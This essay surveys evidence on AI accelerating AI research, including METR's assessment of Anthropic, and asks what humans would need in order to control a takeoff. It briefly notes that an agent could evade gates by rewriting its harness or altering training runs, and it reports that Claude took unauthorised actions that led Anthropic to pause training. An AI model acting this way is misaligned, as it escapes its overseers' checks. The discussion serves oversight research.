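Ord assumes that generation time has a minimum and that ability has an eventual limit, which makes the explosion happen in phases. At first, people do all the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, research approaches machine speed and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, ability grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the gains run out and the curve flattens into an S shape. In the two-month example, the growth rate rises until month 45, when the fast exponential phase begins.

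Once generation time stops shrinking, growth is exponential only if each generation multiplies ability by the same factor. Growth would be linear if each generation added a fixed amount instead, and it would stay faster than exponential if the multiplier kept rising.

Li and colleagues examine that last case by adding a delay to Jones's equation. The difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's technology, but the AI workforce has only the ability of some months ago, because newer ideas haven't yet gone into a deployed system. Within any one delay period, the size of the workforce is already settled, so it can make only finite progress, and a fixed delay of any length therefore rules out a singularity. But if software returns are strong enough to accelerate progress (r above 1), the logarithm of ability still grows exponentially. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm eventually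 doubles about every 6.4 months. Ability might rise from a thousand times some baseline to a million times in one such period, and to a trillion times in the next.

In that case, the acceleration comes from larger steps between generations instead of shorter rounds. Whether this is more realistic than Ord's steady exponential depends mostly on whether r stays above 1, which is very uncertain because research compute is scarce. Li and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover a system with a second, instant feedback channel. An AI that improves its harness between training runs has something close to such a channel, though if Ord is right about harnesses, it would soon stop producing gains.

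Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself and produces the perfectly rational, almost omniscient machine people often picture. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it has. Training data may lack information about some fields, particularly skills that people can't put into words. A system might also become too large or complicated to keep improving. Resources are limited too, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and the others are far away. Two explosions that began with different kinds of AI could therefore level off at quite different levels of ability, though any of these ceilings might still be far above human ability.

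### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord's theorem does not rule out dangerously fast progress. People who work on these models use curves with a singularity because such a curve may fit part of the rise better than an exponential, and could keep fitting over many orders of magnitude before a floor or a ceiling took effect. Hardly any of them expect ability to become infinite. Progress could also become dangerous with no change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord gives this example to warn against reading his result as reassurance.

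### Choosing a measure

How growth looks also depends on the measure of ability. As with chess ratings, progress that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another, and there may be no fact about which scale is right. So a claim that AI ability is growing "faster than exponentially" means little without a named measure. Claims about singularities depend less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

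However, some pairs of measures can disagree. Suppose a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, while reliability rises from 90 per cent to 99 to 99.9. If the system stops making mistakes, the first measure becomes infinite, but the second only reaches 100 per cent. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the first equations describing it had a singularity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

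Ord thinks METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long people would need for the tasks an AI can complete, has the same weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the routine computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas. Efficiency is also an imperfect stand-in for intelligence. Most of the economic models track how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply, and Ord says they really describe a "labour explosion".

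### What a few years of data can show

If an AI system's ability grows by 10 per cent in one month and 20 per cent in the next, and the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability increases about 310-fold in the first year but remains finite forever. On the usual economic equation, however, a rising growth rate means that a singularity is coming. Weak returns now don't rule out a singularity either, because returns could become much stronger later. We can't tell from any finite stretch of data whether ability will become infinite, because that depends on all future gains and generation times.

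Ord therefore treats a measured feedback strength above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. It would help to know whether the feedback strength is rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink, which is one reason he wants companies to report their generation times. Close to the boundary, small differences in the inputs lead to completely different outcomes, and measurements of AI ability are too rough to detect those differences.

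Even the easier task of distinguishing acceleration from steady growth takes time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting pace, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. They use a version of their model with no delay and allow a 5 per cent chance of error. If each improvement is 1 per cent, the observer needs about 130 of them, and roughly 60 per cent of the expected time before the singularity still remains. If each improvement doubles ability, the observer needs eight or nine, which leaves only about a tenth of the time. The warning therefore comes later when the same acceleration arrives in a few large generations rather than many small ones. Real observers know much less, so they would probably need longer.

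## How much of the work of building a successor AI does now

People outside the AI companies depend mostly on what the companies publish about their progress. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells the AI they describe, so it matters how the company got each number. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* divides the making of a model into engineering, which covers the code, the infrastructure and the running of training, and research, which means deciding which experiments to run and what to make of the results. AI has taken over much more of the engineering than of the research.

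### Code, training runs and review

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other automatic tools.

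Staff at Anthropic don't all agree about the quality of this code. Many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decides which sessions count as successes, so the increase is probably more reliable than the 76 per cent figure itself.

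AI also helps keep training runs going. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally have taken a person two to three days. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex for similar work on that model's own training.

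*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI helps Google DeepMind researchers design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. Neither source gives AI's share of the work, which could range from a small part to most of it.

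An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are final. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which very good engineers had missed. People still review code too, but Claude writes it faster than they can read it, so they have become a bottleneck.

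### Experiments with a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

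The test is most useful for comparing models, and the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year is very large. It doesn't show that Claude can make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and engineers have already tuned the code for large runs. When AlphaEvolve sped up a routine in Gemini's training, for example, total training time fell by only 1 per cent.

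Anthropic has also tried giving agents a whole research project. They worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

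The agents worked on a research problem rather than a programming exercise, and they did nearly all of the work once people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. However, they had far more working time than two people have in a week. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so they may partly have found methods that suited the small models in the test. The problem had a clear numerical score, and a self-improvement loop should do best on problems of that kind.

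### Choosing what to try next

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

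The human had chosen badly in these moments, so a model could win without being especially good. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If we take both rates at face value, a model would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad. Anthropic warns against treating the 64 per cent as a contest between model and human. The results do show that models are improving at this kind of choice, at least in another Claude's judgement.

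### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs coding and other work, such as thinking and reading results, in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could complete only twice as many projects, because the other work would take as long as before. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after a rule about speeding up computers.

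Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, makes the less strict assumption that more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. He uses a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's estimate of the gain stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a worse substitute, coding must have become about 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If it is a better substitute, researchers would spend most of their day coding, at about five times the old speed.

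All of this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful. If AI speeds up important code less than routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and the middle of that range would lower his estimate to about 2. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive map of a project's tasks or a complete second analysis to check one number. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His estimate excludes any help AI gives with work other than coding.

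Research also needs compute, which doesn't grow just because researchers work faster. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain. In April 2026 Anthropic said AI's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress, which fits these figures.

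The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. They compared working with Mythos Preview to working with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. In METR's trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

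AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the new data are unreliable. Many developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. Their absence made the measured speed-up too low, and this bias grows as the tools improve.

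In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time tasks take, and value, meaning what a worker's team or managers would find useful. Building a chart nobody needs in an hour instead of a week is a large gain in speed but almost none in value. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, partly for its sample size and question framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

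### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To avoid these problems, METR looked at how quickly the models themselves improve. At Anthropic's invitation, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

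The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates the speed-up by fitting one straight line to the scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since, then dividing the new slope by the old one. The recent line rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier one, so Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

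A straight line on such an index corresponds to steady percentage growth in effective compute. If effective compute used to grow tenfold in a year, doubling the slope means that it now grows a hundredfold. The ratio depends on which models go into the calculation and how METR fits the lines. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the following estimates:

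| Comparison | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's scores for the earlier period were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

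METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but is very unsure. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

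Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

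Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its public August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Whether the factor has reached 2 matters partly because Anthropic's safety rules refer to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

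### Other explanations for the steeper line

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Hardly anyone thought AI assistance had caused that change, because agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. The best models are not improving at four times the original pace, as they should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling.

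A change in training method can double the slope of an ability index without AI doing any more of the research. Epoch AI found some evidence for this. On three of its four measures of ability, reasoning models jumped ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth showed no acceleration.

When a different company takes the lead, it can also look like a general acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's own growth rate was rising.

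In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. A jump with no change in slope seems to be ruled out. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model's arrival and its impact, so it would be odd for AI assistance to show up in the scores so soon.

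METR may be able to answer these objections with the evidence that Anthropic removed. From the public evidence, we can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, but much less confident that AI is the main reason.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

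Overall progress combines better algorithms with more training compute. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with a threefold gain from algorithms and the rest from compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, the lab needs a thirtyfold gain from algorithms to reach hundredfold growth a year, so algorithms must improve about three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

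Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour, because the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in progress. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a gain in labour of about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, but she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

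Kwa's figures for the spring are much lower. If research was 1.8 times as fast and compute grew at its old rate, the same arithmetic gives overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Researchers may have sped up a great deal between the spring and October, when they had stronger internal models, or AI may have been helping with much more than code. Something other than AI labour may also have caused part of the acceleration. We can't use the staff's twelvefold figure to decide between these explanations, because developers have badly misjudged their own speed before.

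### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

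The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that about a month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. According to the article, he didn't claim that this process runs on its own, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

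The October report and Kavukcuoglu's remarks could both be right. Because ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may now supply much of that extra effort. The index would then rise steadily even though AI was contributing a lot. But the report is better evidence about the pace of improvement, because it drew on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants of one generation, so their quick release doesn't show that each generation is a bigger improvement.

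OpenAI's best-known figure is that the share of its research compute used by internal coding AI grew 100-fold. This suggests that its researchers rely heavily on coding agents, since a lab wouldn't give scarce chips to these agents unless it expected them to be useful. But the share may have started out tiny, and the figure measures AI use rather than research output. Similarly, OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex describes which tasks AI did but not how much sooner the model was ready as a result.

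### What people still do

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life" that it might soon. People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach won't work. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. A commenter on a forum copy of Kwa's note described a similar experience in product development, where the team could test more ideas more cheaply but found good ones about as often as before.

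Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. New designs that change the field arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is less than a tenth of the work. If AI did everything else, each researcher could steer many more projects at once, even if Claude never developed good taste in research. This is a reasonable argument for a large speed-up, but it assumes that labs have the compute to run all those projects and that people can judge the results quickly enough.

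Researchers disagree about how far this will go. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, is based on interviews with 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the systems most capable of AI research for internal use. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the large increases in AI-written code at Anthropic, so some researchers may have changed their minds.

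### Forecasts and the trouble with extrapolating

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward sharply. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast saw only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The authors now see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

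Other extrapolations give similar dates. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

These forecasts aren't independent. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one lab, and Cotra starts from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If reasoning training explains much of the steeper line, the case for such early dates is much weaker.

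METR's estimate describes a change from one roughly straight line to a steeper one. For progress to compound as Cotra describes, the line has to keep getting steeper, and a year of data can't show whether it will. Her partial answer is that even a steady doubled pace requires more and more help from AI as ideas get harder to find. But that help could grow just fast enough to hold the new pace. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, each point on the index raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, while self-sustaining acceleration required 15. That is consistent with AI's help only holding the pace, although the calibration uses data from before the summer.

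However, forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up progress. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw Anthropic's data.

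## What people would need in order to control a takeoff

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. People can lose control in several ways, so we need to define control before we can say what those tools would have to do.

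### Four abilities

Here, control over a takeoff means that at each step people can do all of the following:

- see the step, which means knowing that a new system exists or is in the making, what went into it and what work it is doing;
- judge whether it is safe to let the new system help build the next one;
- change or reject the new system if it isn't safe;
- finish all this before the next step begins.

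Only some people may have these abilities. A lab's researchers might see every step while the public sees almost nothing. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2026) expects AI research to be automated almost entirely out of public view, probably without any single event that outsiders could recognise. He compares the public to a bystander who hardly notices the difference between a sports car passing at 200 miles an hour and another passing at 300.

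Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, and would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has committed to this. These evaluators could see a step and help judge it, but their job is to verify and report, so someone else would have to stop it.

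### Speed, step size and reversibility

When people call a takeoff gradual, they may mean that it takes a long time, that it happens in small steps, or that they could undo any step that went wrong. A takeoff can have two of these properties and still escape human control because it lacks the third.

An AI system can improve too fast for people to review it, even if each improvement is small and reversible. Suppose a system improves itself by 1 per cent every night, and the lab keeps all the earlier versions so that anyone can restore yesterday's. If a proper review takes a month, then by the time reviewers finish, the system will be about 35 per cent better than the version they reviewed.

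Suppose a lab builds a successor to its AI system every two years and keeps it in a sealed data centre, where staff can delete it at any time. They have plenty of time for testing, but the successor is so far ahead of the last system that it gets full marks on every existing test, and nobody knows what to try next. The step in capability is too large, and extra time helps only if people can use it to invent better tests.

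Another lab produces one successor a year, each only a little better than the last, and the staff understand them well. The lab publishes the weights of one. Eight months later somebody finds a dangerous flaw in it, but thousands of people already have copies and nobody can recall them.

A rule that makes labs wait between generations would help in the first of these cases. It would help little if a step were too large, and not at all if the weights were already public.

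### The argument for step-by-step control

Many people hope that checking each generation would keep a takeoff gradual enough to oversee. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Each successor is a separate object that people can hold before it builds the next.
2. Tests reveal what matters about it.
3. People can alter it or refuse to use it.
4. They will do so when the tests go badly.
5. No other route to more capable AI runs unchecked.

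If all five are true, no system starts building its successor until people have approved it, so the takeoff can't go faster than the checks, however fast AI could have improved by itself. This argument doesn't depend on weak feedback or a ceiling on intelligence, so it would hold even if the most explosive growth models were right.

The argument needs all its premises to be true at once. There are large questions about whether tests reveal enough, whether labs and governments would hold back, and whether they could close off other routes. Premises 1 and 3 are about what people are able to do.

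### Holding a successor before it goes to work

When training ends, a successor is a file of weights that does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips. People can keep it out of use while they test it, and they still have the older system to compare it with or go back to. Labs can also intervene earlier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage describing how Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. A gate is a check that a system must pass before anyone trains, uses or releases the next generation, and this delay worked as a gate before training.

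Developers don't always wait until a model is finished before using it for AI research. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training, so an approval check at the end of training would have come too late to prevent the model from doing AI research.

Agents also change training runs while they are in progress. Claude experimented on running jobs at Anthropic to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of jobs. The repair was useful, but an agent with similar access might also be able to change the data or scoring that shapes the next model. The finished weights would contain the effects, and people might not think to test for them. A lab would therefore need to put partly trained versions behind gates too, and record every change an agent makes to a run.

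The argument is harder to apply to continuous updating. Anthropic imagines a future in which Claude is "continuously improved by Claude itself", and Ord notes that some feedback loops won't have clear, discrete generations. If a lab updated a model's weights every hour, it would produce 8,760 versions a year, none of them obviously the successor. People could create discrete generations by freezing a version once a month, testing it, and allowing only approved versions to do AI research. They would have to compare each frozen version with the last approved one, since no single hourly update would look important.

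An agent can avoid a gate on new weights by rewriting its harness instead of its weights. If Ord is right that such rewriting soon stops producing gains, the agent could improve only a limited amount between gates. But a safety test covers a model in a particular harness, and new tools or a longer memory might make the same model dangerous. Labs can prevent these changes by locking the harness, as long as the agent can't undo the lock.

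The first premise therefore holds for large pretraining runs, which most big gains still require. For other work, whether it holds depends on how labs organise that work, and they could easily do so in ways that make the premise false.

### Altering or refusing it

Labs can still interrupt their own work. After Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This does not show that companies will keep doing so when it could lose them the lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that ad hoc slowdowns are a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can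 verify.

Refusing a system takes less understanding than altering it, just as someone who can't repair a bridge can still close it. To alter a successor, people need to know what caused a fault and which change would remove it rather than hide it. They can refuse a successor without knowing either, as long as they can judge that the evidence for it isn't good enough and have an alternative to use instead.

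Dependence on AI weakens both options. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024. If they spent no more time reading code than before, they would spend an eighth as much time on each line. One employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and others when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Ball extends his comparison to a sports car that teaches itself to fly and builds a joystick for its driver. The people inside can tell the public what the car did, though they didn't do it themselves.

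Conitzer compares someone who approves a step only because an AI argues it is safe to a judge who has to decide on bail and is told only that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He thinks that if experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar kind of decision, people will find it very hard to push back when a superhuman AI argues about an even more capable one. He also points out that leading models have failed in several new ways over the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated these failures. An approval process therefore needs people who understand enough to notice problems that nobody listed in advance.

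Labs could measure how much they depend on AI by picking a recent change at random and asking the staff who approved it to explain, without AI help, why it works. They could also have a team spend a week using only an older model that it trusts. If a lab can't run its training without its newest system, rejecting that system means stopping work, so managers will have a strong motive to find it acceptable. People can still refuse a successor today, but their ability to alter one intelligently is less certain and will probably decline as AI does more of the work.

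### What a three-month check would cost

Checks slow a fast process much more than a slow one. In the imaginary takeoff described earlier, rounds last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months and then settle at two months each. Suppose people spend three months checking each new system, and nobody works on the next generation until they finish.

| Round | Without the check | With the check | Times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
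| 1 | 24 months | 27 months | 1.125 |
| 2 | 12 months | 15 months | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6 months | 9 months | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 5 | 2 months | 5 months | 2.5 |

The five rounds take 62 months instead of 47. After that, the lab completes 2.4 generations a year instead of six. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the yearly increase in speed falls from 64-fold to about fivefold.

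The check slows development the least at the start, when the systems are weak and people understand them fairly well, and the most later on, when a mistake would do the most harm. A company that accepted the check when it made each round an eighth longer will be much more tempted to drop it once it makes each round more than twice as long.

The lab could instead always spend an eighth of each round on checking. But by the fifth round, that would leave only about a week for checking. People can't examine much in a week, so AI would have to do most of the work, and whoever signed the approval would be in the position of Conitzer's judge.

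While a lab checks a new model, it can continue other work, including research with the older model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on self-improvement. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

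This means the lab loses much less time by waiting. If the new model does research twice as fast as the old one, the old model does in three months what the new one would do in a month and a half, so the lab loses only a month and a half. If the new model is just 10 per cent faster, the lab loses about eight days.

Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods for new frontier models in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of a takeoff. A 60-day wait for each new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add only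 84 days, even if all progress stopped during every wait.

These are good reasons to doubt that short waits would gain much time, but a check is also meant to stop dangerous models. Two weeks of testing that uncovered something serious and led the lab to scrap the model would do far more good than a six-month wait for a model the lab was going to approve anyway. Gould and Bostock's figures are for the case where every model goes into use as soon as its wait is over.

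Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", but it only loosely resembles one in a reactor. Fermi moved his rod in response to his instrument readings, whereas a fixed wait stays the same regardless of the test results. The wait would be more like a control rod if a government agency had discretion to lengthen it, as Amodei proposes.

Lifland (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, some gates would have to stay shut for years, and a check lasting a few months would give people a false sense of control.

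### Whether weak self-improvers come first

Step-by-step control would be easier if people could practise on systems that are only moderately good at improving AI. Christiano argues that they will have the chance, because he expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build it first.

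Christiano and Yudkowsky's exchange on takeoff includes an argument about the handover of AI research from humans to AI. Suppose researchers regularly measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human input, and that it gets steadily better. AI will overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, because if AI were already much faster by then, it would have overtaken them sooner. So progress just after the handover should be about as fast as it was just before.

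Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that weaker systems will come first but doubts that people will get much warning from them. He says an almost critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one, but only an hour before. A pile in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones behaves very differently from one in which it leads to 1.001. He thinks mediocre self-improving systems might come a month before great ones, or possibly an hour.

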